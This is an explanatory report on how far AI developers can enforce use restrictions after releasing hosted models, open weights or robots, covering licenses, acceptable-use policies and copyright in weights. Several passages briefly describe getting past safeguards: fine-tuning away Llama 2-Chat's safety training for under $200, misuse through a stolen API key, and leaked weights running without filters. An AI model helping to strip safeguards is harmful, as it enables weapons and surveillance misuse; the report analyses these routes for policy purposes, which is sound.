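# Can developers enforce use restrictions after AI hardware or weights leave their control?

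## What control a developer loses when weights or machines change hands

A use restriction is a rule in which a product's maker forbids certain uses of it after delivery. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) attach such rules to chatbots, downloadable models, robots and chips, often forbidding use for weapons or surveillance. An AI model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model and change it. Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access over a network. Others publish it, and robot makers sell machines with the software already inside. The developer's means of enforcing a weapons ban differ greatly across these cases, even though the wording may be much the same.

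In January 2025, a video went viral of a rifle on a motorized mount that aimed and fired in response to spoken commands. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the device used OpenAI's Realtime API to interpret the commands. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, here to a model on OpenAI's servers.) OpenAI forbids using its services to develop or use weapons. It cut off the builder, known as STS 3D, and told Futurism that it had found the violation and ordered the builder to stop before Futurism asked about it. Because the video had gone viral, the case is weak evidence that OpenAI would have caught a quieter builder. But OpenAI could enforce its rule without a court or the builder's cooperation. The builder kept the rifle and the mount but lost the service that interpreted the commands.

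Meta is in a weaker position with its Llama models, whose weights it publishes under a restrictive license. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that researchers undid the safety training of one version, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. Someone who wanted the model's help with a weapon could do the same in private. Meta would have no account to close and no traffic to inspect, and it could not take the model back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for downloadable models, stresses that nobody can recall them after release. If Meta learned of the breach, it could object and, in principle, sue.

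A purchased robot falls somewhere between the two. In 2021 the art group MSCHF strapped a paintball gun to Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. According to Vice, the company replied that its terms of sale forbid using the robot to harm or intimidate people or animals, and that a violation voids the warranty on the $74,500 machine. Vice took the statement to mean that the company has no control over a Spot once a customer owns it. The company now claims some control in its contract. Under the *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), as revised in December 2025, weapon use automatically ends the buyer's software license, and the company "may disable some or all Product functionality".

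The rifle depended on a hosted model, which stays on servers the developer controls. Llama is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights. People often call such models open source, but most developers withhold the training code and data, and some restrict use, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" instead. Someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also weaken the model's safeguards. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and runs a device such as Spot. A license gives someone permission, on set terms, to use software or weights that another party has rights in. An acceptable-use policy (AUP) lists the uses a developer forbids and becomes binding through a license or terms of service.

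### The range of custody

According to Toh and Jain, a model's host can monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all seven powers over any copy that someone has downloaded.

Hosts do use these powers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About two thirds of them had used AI to write malware. In June 2026 the company banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The ban came before the platform was operational, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*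 (2026). These cases don't show how much misuse the company missed.

Attackers can get past a host by using a stolen access key, because their traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer. In one case described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals stole an AI access key from a victim's software vendor and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations.

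A developer that hosts its own model can also shut it off for everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No developer could do the same to weights already on other people's disks. The episode also showed that a host may not know enough about its users to cut off only the ones a rule covers.

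Several arrangements fall between full hosting and full publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a scale for models that runs from fully closed, through access by app or API, to weights, data and code that anyone may use without restriction. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the decisive break on a similar scale where weights become publicly downloadable. With more closed releases, the developer can still update filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the system down. Both scales describe public releases, so the table below adds positions for private deployments and machines. It shows the usual arrangements, but a particular contract or design can change an entry.

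| Custody | See the use | Refuse a request | Ban a user | Patch | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's own cloud | Only what the customer or the software reports | Through safeguards shipped with the model | The customer as a whole | With the customer's cooperation | Only if the software needs a periodic online check |
| Isolated network | Only by visit or audit | Through shipped safeguards | No, though the developer can withhold new versions | By hand, if the customer agrees | Only if the copy expires by itself |
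| Connected device | What the device reports | Through firmware | Often, through the owner's account | Over the network | If the maker built in the means |
| Offline device | No | Through firmware | No | No | Only by a built-in timer |
| Published weights | No | Through trained-in refusals, until a holder removes them | No | New versions, which holders may ignore | No |
| Leaked weights | No | Through whatever refusals the stolen version had | No | No | No |

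When a model moves into a customer's own cloud account, the developer first loses the ability to identify individual users. It knows which bank or ministry signed the contract, but it may never learn which employee typed a request. On a network isolated from the internet, the developer also stops receiving regular reports, and updates arrive only if someone carries them in. Even then, the developer knows who has the copy, and a customer that wants the next version has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

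A developer can keep some control over a connected device even after the buyer owns the hardware. Under Boston Dynamics' terms, the buyer takes title to the robot on delivery but only licenses the software that makes it walk. Buyers also agree that the company may use data the robot records. The stated purposes are support requests and product improvement, so the clause is a weak basis for policing use, although the data might reveal a breach. If the owner keeps the device off the network, reports and updates stop, leaving the maker with whatever limits it built into the firmware.

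Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer knows who holds them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer also cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the external filters that check prompts and answers. Only safeguards trained into the weights come with them, and fine-tuning can often remove those. A host can correct a flaw for all users at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

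Leaked weights are even worse for the developer. A thief has not agreed to any license, and the stolen model may be more capable than any the developer would have published. It may also lack the safeguards that the developer adds before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that data centers might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

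Developers usually cannot regain control once they lose it. An owner can take a robot offline, and a customer can copy a poorly protected file out of its cloud account, without asking anyone, and the developer cannot reverse either step. Some developers therefore give up control in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered wider access, including an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer time to find problems while it can still act on them, but it does not help with problems discovered after the weights are published.

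### Prevention and punishment

Prevention, one of two ways a developer can enforce a restriction, makes the forbidden act impossible or at least difficult. Examples include a hosted model that refuses to plan an attack, a firmware lock that rejects unapproved software, and Boston Dynamics' check of its buyers against the US government's list of denied persons. Prevention works on people the developer cannot identify and on people who do not care what they signed. But it has to stop even the most skilled person who tries to get around it, at least where that person can share the result.

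Punishment leaves the act possible and attaches a cost to it afterwards. It needs four things in turn:

1. The rule binds the user.
2. Someone sees the breach.
3. Someone identifies the user.
4. A consequence follows.

The whole route fails if any one step fails. If *b*, *s*, *i* and *c* stand for the chance that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, then the chance that a breach ends in a consequence is *b* × *s* × *i* × *c*. If each step succeeds four times in five, the product is about 0.41, so most violators escape even though each step usually works. If outsiders notice only one breach in twenty, the chance of a consequence cannot exceed 0.05, however good the license and however willing the courts. A user who weighs gains against risks will obey only when that chance, multiplied by the loss from punishment, exceeds the gain from the forbidden use. A large enough penalty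 can therefore make up for poor detection, provided the user has something to lose.

The rifle case passed all four steps, and OpenAI handled most of them itself. The builder had accepted OpenAI's terms, the breach was on video, the account identified its holder, and OpenAI imposed the consequence. Such a ban is also partly preventive, since it blocks the next request. With Spot, MSCHF made detection easy by publishing a teaser video, which an owner with worse intentions would be unlikely to do. Each step is doubtful for published weights. Someone who gets a copy from a third party may never have agreed to the license, the developer gets no reports from a private computer, and a developer that does find a violator has no service to withdraw. It has to ask a court, a hosting site or a government for help.

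### Who holds the copy

Whether a restriction works also depends on whom it has to stop. Tse and colleagues sort the users of open-weight models by skill and resources, from ordinary users who rely on other people's tools to organizations with resources comparable to a developer's. That ordering is useful for questions about prevention. Punishment depends more on whether anyone can find the holder and impose a penalty that matters to them, and on that basis we can usefully distinguish four kinds of holder.

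Use restrictions are easiest to enforce against large firms. They have assets and a reputation to protect, and their lawyers read licenses before the engineers download anything. Many also depend on services that a government can order to comply. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on dangerous open-weight models would be effective against ordinary companies because they get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The article concedes that enforcement is harder against offshore companies and customers.

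Small firms and hobbyists are numerous and mostly invisible to the developer, and suing one of them would seldom be worth the cost. Inconvenience is much of what restrains them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards, and that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to casual misuse. But Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users then need only download. The size of the largest open-weight models offers some protection, since running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power.

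Criminals undermine punishment at the third step by hiding who they are, and the stolen access key shows that they can do this even from a host. A license adds little deterrence, because someone who risks prison for extortion will not worry much about being sued for breaching an acceptable use policy. Only prevention and police action are likely to matter.

States have skill, money and some immunity from other countries' courts. A company can still cut them off from a hosted model. Anthropic, for example, reported that it had disrupted operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, one of which it linked to Russian espionage. But a state agency with a copy of the weights can run them on its own computers under its own law. A developer's home government poses a different problem because it may be a valued customer and can also give the developer orders, as the Commerce Department did in June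 2026. These types of holder can also overlap. Anthropic's cases include commercial spyware vendors, which are legally companies but may have states as customers.

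## What licenses and acceptable-use policies forbid

A developer can punish a use of published weights only if some text forbids it. Meta's terms for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, combine most of the restrictions that other developers use separately. They are set out in two documents, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

### The Llama 4 terms

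Meta gives users a free, worldwide license to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. People accept the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. The license covers whatever "intellectual property or other rights" Meta owns in the materials. This wording avoids the unsettled question of whether copyright protects weights.

Users must also obey Meta's acceptable-use policy, which the license incorporates through a web address. They promise not to use Llama 4, or allow others to use it, for a long list of purposes. These include crimes such as terrorism, human trafficking and fraud, as well as work that is often lawful, such as military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. The policy also forbids removing the model's safety measures, so fine-tuning the model to strip its safeguards is a breach whatever the user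 does with it afterwards.

Anyone who passes on Llama 4, or a product or service that contains it, must supply a copy of the license and prominently display "Built with Llama". Copies of the model itself must keep a notice of Meta's copyright. A developer that uses Llama's outputs to train another model and distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama". Meta relies on each new recipient accepting the terms by using the model, and doesn't require distributors to obtain signatures.

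A company needs separate permission from Meta to use Llama 4 if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the threshold refers to users of the company's products and services in general, including hardware. A company that passes 700 million later keeps its rights, because the test covers only the month before release. Fortune (2023) reported the same threshold for Llama 2.

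Meta may terminate the Llama license for any breach, but it first has to learn of the breach. After termination, the user must stop using the model and delete it. The license ends automatically for anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. California law governs the agreement and California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction, even for European users, whose contract is with Meta's Irish subsidiary.

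The license contains no clause allowing Meta to amend it. Whether Meta can change the AUP for existing users is less clear, because the license links to the policy instead of attaching it, and the policy refers readers to the "most recent copy" online. Meta could argue that users agreed to whatever version is posted there. A user could reply that they accepted only the version posted at the time. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated log, shows that Meta edited its hosted Llama 3 license on August 13, 2026, though only to replace web addresses. In a dispute over a more serious change, each side would need a dated copy of the terms.

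### Other ways to write the rules

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, combines free use of a model with a standard list of forbidden uses. One widely known version comes from BigCode, an open research collaboration on models that write code. Its 14 behavioral-use clauses forbid, among other things, using the model for malware, harassment, medical advice meant to replace a professional's, and fully automated decisions in law enforcement and asylum cases. The list does not include weapons or warfare.

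BigCode makes compliance with its use restrictions a condition of its copyright and patent licenses. Meta's license is less explicit about this. The difference can matter in court because breaking a condition may infringe copyright, while breaking a covenant (a promise) is only a breach of contract.

BigCode's license is also stricter than Meta's about passing the terms on. According to BigCode's guide to the license, people may share the model under any legal agreement that contains the same use restrictions or similar ones with the same purpose. This requirement also covers modified versions, which BigCode defines broadly enough to include a new model trained on the old one's output. BigCode reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although it has no obvious way to do so with downloaded weights.

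Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began with a much lighter restriction. Its license for Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, adds one sentence to the MIT license, a short and very permissive open-source license. That sentence requires any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display "Kimi K2" on its interface. The license does not include a list of harmful uses.

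The license for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (July 2026) goes further and is no longer called "modified MIT" (Willison, 2026). A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million from all sources over any 12 months. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free") compares a startup that earns $19 million entirely from selling model access, and owes nothing, with a cloud giant that could need an agreement as soon as it begins offering K3. Purely internal use is exempt, so an army could run K3 on its own computers for targeting without breaching the license, provided it obeyed the applicable law.

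Alibaba took a third route with many of its Qwen models, releasing them under Apache 2.0, another permissive open-source license, and publishing a usage policy separately. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that neither the licenses nor the models' documentation pages refer to that policy. They argue that Apache 2.0 doesn't allow for such a policy anyway, because the license grants broad, unconditional rights and lists all the conditions for redistribution. Someone who downloads such a model and follows Apache 2.0 has a good argument that they never agreed to the usage policy.

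Companies that host a model can add their own rules. Databricks, for example, prohibits customers of its Kimi service from using the models' output to train competing models, a ban that does not appear in the K3 license. NVIDIA also applies its own terms to a model it hosts, which the original developer released under Apache 2.0. These added terms bind the host's customers, who can often avoid them by getting the weights elsewhere.

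### Clear lines and visible breaches

The restrictions in these texts fall into six kinds. The table gives an example of each and a judgment of how easily an outsider could detect a violation.

| Restriction | Example | Is the line clear? | Would outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | Llama 4: no fraud, malware or disinformation | For plain crimes, yes; for "disinformation" or "harm", often not | Rarely, unless the user publishes the output and someone traces it to the model |
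| Military use | Llama 4: no use related to the military or warfare | For weapons, yes; for office work, no | Rarely, unless a contract or publicity reveals it |
| Territory | Llama 4: no license for EU companies to use multimodal models | Yes | The company's location is public, but its use of the model may not be |
| Company size | Kimi K3: separate agreement for large hosting businesses | Mostly, though it can depend on unpublished revenue | Usually, because hosts advertise the models they sell |
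| Attribution | Kimi K2: display the name in very large products | Yes, apart from what counts as "prominently" | Only if someone knows which model the product contains |
| Training other models | Llama 3: no use of outputs to improve other models | For deliberate copying, yes | Seldom |

Meshed Insights' *No To “No Hacking” Clauses* (2017) uses a proposed ban on "hacking" to show how hard it is to define a forbidden use. Model licenses have the same difficulty. Meta defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information that is intended to mislead "or does" mislead, which on a literal reading covers an honest mistake that people believe. The scope of Meta's military ban is also unclear. Planning an attack with Llama 4 would clearly breach it, but using the model to run an army's payroll might not, because Meta lists military use among activities that risk death or injury.

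More detailed guidance can help, as when Meta explains its restriction on critical infrastructure with the example of an electric company, which may not use Llama to manage a city's grid but may use it for unrelated work. Meta also invites researchers, government agencies and others to request permission for forbidden uses, and decides case by case. An outsider who discovers a military user may therefore be unable to tell whether Meta has privately approved the use.

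The territorial limit in Llama 4 applies only to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta does not license them to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their main place of business there. According to Meta, a US company may still have its European staff work with the models and may sell the resulting product in Europe. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that Meta backed a similar clause for the earlier Llama 3.2 by blocking downloads from the EU through Hugging Face. The block did not stop people outside the EU from passing copies to people inside it.

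Outsiders can generally check limits on large commercial services more easily than bans on harmful use. A cloud company cannot secretly sell a model to thousands of customers, but fraudsters have good reason to hide which model wrote their scam emails. Meta's AUP lists an email address where people can report breaches that Meta cannot see itself.

### Why open-source licenses leave out use limits

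The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licenses, does not accept licenses with restrictions of this kind. Its definition prohibits discrimination against "persons or groups" and against "fields of endeavor", meaning areas of activity such as business or genetic research. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) states that the rule on fields was mainly intended to exclude license traps that would prevent commercial use. The rule also excludes bans on harmful use. Asked whether a developer can stop "evil people" from using a program, the Initiative says no, because freedom for everyone includes them.

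Perens (1999), in *The Open Source Definition*, argued against restricting how software may be used. The University of California, Berkeley, had licensed a circuit-design program on terms that barred the South African police from using it. Perens thought the motive was laudable under apartheid, but the restriction remained after apartheid ended, and everyone who built on the program had to keep it. He also argued that people would never agree on which uses to forbid. He thought software should be equally available to an abortion clinic and to its opponents, and that such disputes belonged in Congress. He saw no need for a license to repeat the criminal law. The GNU Project argues in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that use restrictions would achieve little of their purpose and could wreck the free software community.

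Perens' point about crime is persuasive for fraud and malware. It is weaker for lawful uses that a developer considers harmful, such as some military work or automated asylum decisions, where the license may be the only rule. His worry about restrictions that spread and outlast their reasons applies to RAILs, whose use restrictions carry over to every derived model.

Under the definition, developers must choose between restricting use and calling a release open source. The EU's AI Act gives them a reason to choose open source. Chae and colleagues explain that the Act generally exempts developers that use a free and open-source license from giving technical documentation to companies building on their models, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that adds use limits may lose that exemption.

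### How common use restrictions are

Most of the popular open-weight models have no binding list of forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licenses and 17.8% had custom licenses that included an acceptable-use policy. They counted Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, as their own category because Google applied a separate use policy to them. The permissive group includes the Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, whose licenses don't reference their use policy. The survey counts models rather than users, so it doesn't measure how much of the world's AI use falls under each type of license.

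*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) surveyed the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models, and identified 127 distinct restrictions. Misinformation and harassment were the most common targets, each in 26 policies, while only seven policies explicitly mentioned weapons. Six developers banned using their models' outputs to train other models, and 16 more had broader bans on building competing services. Developers of open-weight models listed an average of 24.5 forbidden uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. One of Klyman's explanations is that a developer gives up less by banning a use when it cannot enforce the ban against individuals anyway.

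Several major developers have since relaxed their terms. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped its ban on training other models and replaced it with the naming rule. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of the industry group OpenUK, who called that license "markedly different from Llama". Google reportedly did the same with Gemma 4, though the evidence is a passing remark by Armbruster. NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that future releases in four of its model families would use OpenMDW, a permissive license written for AI models (*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, 2026). DeepSeek and Z.AI, which once used more restrictive terms, now release leading models under the MIT license.

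Some Chinese developers have instead added license restrictions, mostly to protect their revenue. Alibaba kept Apache 2.0 for its 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model but put the much larger flagship under a custom license. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that businesses with revenue above $50 million need a separate license to offer the flagship as a hosted service or as an "AI work assistant". Alibaba removed the revenue threshold for a later experimental model, so companies of any size in either business need permission for commercial use. These licenses protect Alibaba's coding and office products from competitors using its weights.

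MiniMax, another Chinese developer, changed course twice in 2026. According to Huxiu, it banned all unauthorized commercial use of one model in April, then two months later required authorization for its next model only above $20 million in annual product revenue. The license for its video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A company representative attributed the US exclusion to copyright lawsuits by Hollywood studios, and MiniMax cited changing regulation for the others. These exclusions do more to protect MiniMax from legal risk than to protect the public from the model, and organizations in the excluded places can still apply for permission.

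### What the terms do besides enforcement

Terms that nobody enforces can still shift responsibility onto users. Llama users must indemnify Meta, covering its costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. Klyman criticizes acceptable-use policies for shifting responsibility this way, because users are often badly placed to carry it. A policy against generating self-harm content, for instance, makes little sense as a duty on a vulnerable person who asks a model for help.

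Cooperative users can also learn from the terms what the developer expects. Klyman thinks that most users have no interest in forbidden content and that companies will generally comply to avoid legal risk. Because of omissions in a RAIL's wording, Mitchell (2023) wonders in *Open RAIL M Unclear* how much the license was meant to express ethical concern rather than to pursue violators. Developers also use their lists of forbidden uses internally. Klyman points out that the harms Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid correspond to the uses its policy forbids.

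The newer commercial licenses may serve mainly to get large companies to negotiate. Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August 2026 and sought up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to Reuters reporting that Huxiu cites. The license lets Moonshot sell permission to host a model whose weights anyone can already download.

A written ban also gives a developer grounds to ask a hosting site to take down a model or an application. Chae and colleagues recommend that platforms delist or restrict models repeatedly linked to documented misuse. A developer that released its model under plain Apache 2.0 could still report illegal content or a breach of the site's own rules, but it could not claim that a harmful use violated the license.

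## Whether copyright protects model weights

Copyright binds everyone, with or without a contract, so a company that gets Llama from a third party could not defeat a copyright claim by arguing that it never agreed to Meta's license. Copyright would satisfy the first of the four steps needed for punishment.

Copyright also offers stronger remedies than contract. Callahan (2010) lists them in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, a decision of the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Damages for breach of contract generally cover only the loss the breach caused, which is hard to calculate for a model that the developer gave away. A copyright owner can recover its own losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, which require no proof of loss. The owner can also seek an injunction, the seizure of infringing copies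 and its legal fees. Capped statutory damages would not deter a large company, but an injunction against a product built on the model might.

Meta gets these remedies only if it owns a copyright in the weights and the user's breach infringes that copyright. In cases about ordinary software, courts have ruled on when a breach infringes, but whether developers own a copyright in weights is much less settled.

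### When a breach becomes infringement

Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project that made software for programming the chips in model trains. He accused Matthew Katzer, who sold a competing program, of copying the project's files without following its license, which required users to keep the authors' names and copyright notices and describe any changes. The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (Hochberg, 2008), the appeals court disagreed and sent the case back. The license allowed people to copy, modify and distribute the files "provided that" they followed its terms, and under California law those words usually create a condition. Anyone who distributed modified files without meeting that condition was acting outside the license and could be infringing copyright.

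The injunction was important because the software was free. The parties conceded at the hearing that damages under a contract theory might be impossible to calculate, and Hochberg reasoned that terms like these could be meaningless without injunctions. Most open-weight models are also free, so their developers could face the same problem.

*MDY* limited what a license can achieve this way. Blizzard, the maker of the online game World of Warcraft, forbade players to use bots, and MDY sold a bot called Glider that played the early levels automatically. Playing a game copies it into the computer's working memory, so Blizzard could argue that a player who broke the rules had no permission to make that copy. The trial court accepted that Glider users infringed copyright, and MDY faced a $6.5 million judgment based partly on that finding.

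The appeals court reversed on copyright, though it upheld part of a separate claim about bypassing a digital lock. Callahan set out two requirements for infringement by a licensee:

1. The user's copying must go beyond what the license permits.
2. The breach must involve a right that copyright reserves to the owner, such as reproducing, distributing or adapting the work.

The court borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which someone may make one copy of a book but must not read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies infringes copyright, but reading the forbidden pages only breaks a promise, because copyright gives the owner no control over reading. Glider neither altered nor copied the game, so its users had also only broken a promise. The court worried that software owners could otherwise turn any conduct they disliked into infringement by making the license conditional on avoiding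 it.

### Applying the test to surveillance

Meta's use policy for Llama 2, quoted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), forbids collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without legally required consents. A data broker, for example, might run an unmodified copy of the model on shopping records to guess who is pregnant or ill.

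Meta would first have to show that the ban is a condition. The court in *MDY*, applying Delaware law, read unclear terms as covenants where it could. Llama's license is under California law, but its wording is also open to dispute. BigCode would have an easier time because its license expressly makes compliance a condition. Both would probably fail the second requirement, because guessing that someone is pregnant does not reproduce, distribute or adapt the weights. The broker's computer copies the weights into memory to run them, but the court in *MDY* refused to rely on that kind of copying. The broker has probably broken a promise without infringing copyright, even if the weights are fully protected.

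The developer has a stronger case if the broker fine-tunes the model for that purpose or sells the result. Copyright reserves the rights to adapt and distribute a work to its owner, so a license could grant them only for permitted uses. Callahan cites a case in which an architect was likely to prove that a builder infringed by using licensed plans for a different project, which may have involved unauthorized copying. A developer could likewise argue that someone who downloads weights to spy on people makes an unlicensed copy by downloading them. This argument is plausible, but it is close to the theory the court rejected, and the developer would need evidence of what the user intended when downloading the weights.

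Meta could also terminate the broker's license and sue over any later use. In the Ninth Circuit, which decided *MDY*, running a program can infringe copyright if the user has no license and doesn't own the copy. It is debatable whether the broker owns its copy, because that court treats software users as licensees rather than owners only when the seller, among other things, significantly restricts transfer, and Meta lets anyone pass Llama on.

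Commercial restrictions fit copyright better than bans on harmful use. A cloud company that offers Kimi K3 without the separate agreement Moonshot requires has to copy the weights onto its servers, and Callahan left open the possibility that using a work without making required payments can infringe. Someone who distributes Llama without its copyright notice is in much the same position as Katzer. But bans on building competing models are risky for the developer, because under the doctrine of copyright misuse, courts can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner uses it to gain control that copyright does not grant. Henderson and Lemley cite a 1990 case in which the license barred customers from competing for 99 years.

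### Human authorship

All of this assumes that the developer has a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley argue that it probably does not. Their argument has two main premises, either of which would be enough:

1. Copyright requires a human author, and an automated process produces the weights.
2. Copyright does not cover methods and processes, and weights are purely functional.

The first premise draws on the US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance about AI-generated works, which requires a human to have had "creative control" over a work's expression. The guidance compares writing a prompt to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the customer the author of the painting. Henderson and Lemley think that training a model is similar. People choose the data and the method, but the training process sets the weights, partly at random, and nobody chooses the value of any particular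 weight.

Courts have since confirmed the requirement of a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that he said his AI system had created on its own. According to Mintz (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him on March 18, 2025. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* quotes the court's holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The case gives Henderson and Lemley only limited support, because Thaler had claimed no creative role for himself, while a model developer would claim a large one.

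The developer could point to a long series of human decisions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, a May 2025 report on training, describes many of them. The makers of the Pile, a dataset used to train several language models, combined 22 collections, choosing medical papers to help with medical applications and whole books to help with coherent storytelling. While training Llama 3, Meta added more non-English text to the data to improve the model's performance in other languages. The developer could also cite an 1884 Supreme Court decision on photography, another process in which a machine produces the work. The Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting.

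The comparison with photography is weakest on the most important point, the creator's control over the result. The photographer's choices are visible in the picture, and he could foresee roughly how it would look. Meta's engineers could expect more non-English text to improve the model's Spanish, but they could not have predicted any of the numbers in the file. Many of their choices also aim to improve performance, which copyright does not protect. A developer has a better argument when it uses examples its staff wrote to train a model to adopt a particular voice or viewpoint. Henderson and Lemley respond that even this control is at least as indirect as a prompt. They acknowledge that researchers can now edit some behaviors precisely, but such edits affect only a small part of what a model does.

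Compiled software is a harder comparison for Henderson and Lemley. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts protect object code even though an automatic process made it and people can't read it. A developer could say that training is just another kind of compiler. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a machine's translation of something a programmer wrote. Weights have no such original. People write the training code, but the weights are not a translation of it, since the same code would produce a different model from different data. This seems right, and it makes the first premise strong.

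### Function

The second premise rests on section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which excludes any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation" from protection, whatever form it is written in. A model multiplies its weights by other numbers to turn a prompt into an answer. On this view, the weights are therefore a method, even though they are stored as a file.

Copyright protects software even though all software is functional. In most of the cases Henderson and Lemley rely on, someone had copied a functional part of a program, such as the interface, and written the rest independently, whereas people who download a model copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley concede that some would see a difference, and they answer by returning to the fact that no human wrote the weights.

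Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, an analysis of European law, considers function the more serious obstacle. The EU's Court of Justice has held that expression is not original where its technical function dictates it, and the analysis argues that each weight can be expressed only as the number it is. That is true of a single weight in a finished model but less convincing for the file as a whole, because training is partly random and a second run could produce different numbers that work about as well. Function therefore doesn't dictate one particular set of weights. But the developer didn't choose the set that training happened to produce, so the availability of alternatives doesn't make the weights its original expression. The argument from function therefore seems to depend on the lack of human choice more than either source suggests.

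No court appears to have decided whether a developer owns a copyright in its weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, considers copyright protection for weights unlikely. It adds that weights are probably not patentable, because bare numbers are not a category of invention that patent law recognizes. Meta asserted copyright in takedown notices over Llama in 2023 but eventually gave up as copies spread.

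### The dataset, the database right and the code

A developer could try to claim the weights through copyright in its training dataset. US copyright can protect a collection of material if someone selected or arranged it creatively. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that gathering most of the public internet and filtering it automatically is creative enough. Even if the dataset were protected, that would not make the model a protected version of it, since a model rarely resembles its training data closely enough.

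The EU has a separate database right that rewards investment, so it does not require a human author. It lasts 15 years and lets the owner stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the database. The Wolters Kluwer analysis suggests that weights could qualify and that the right might cover fine-tuned versions, which would help developers enforce their licenses without relying on contract.

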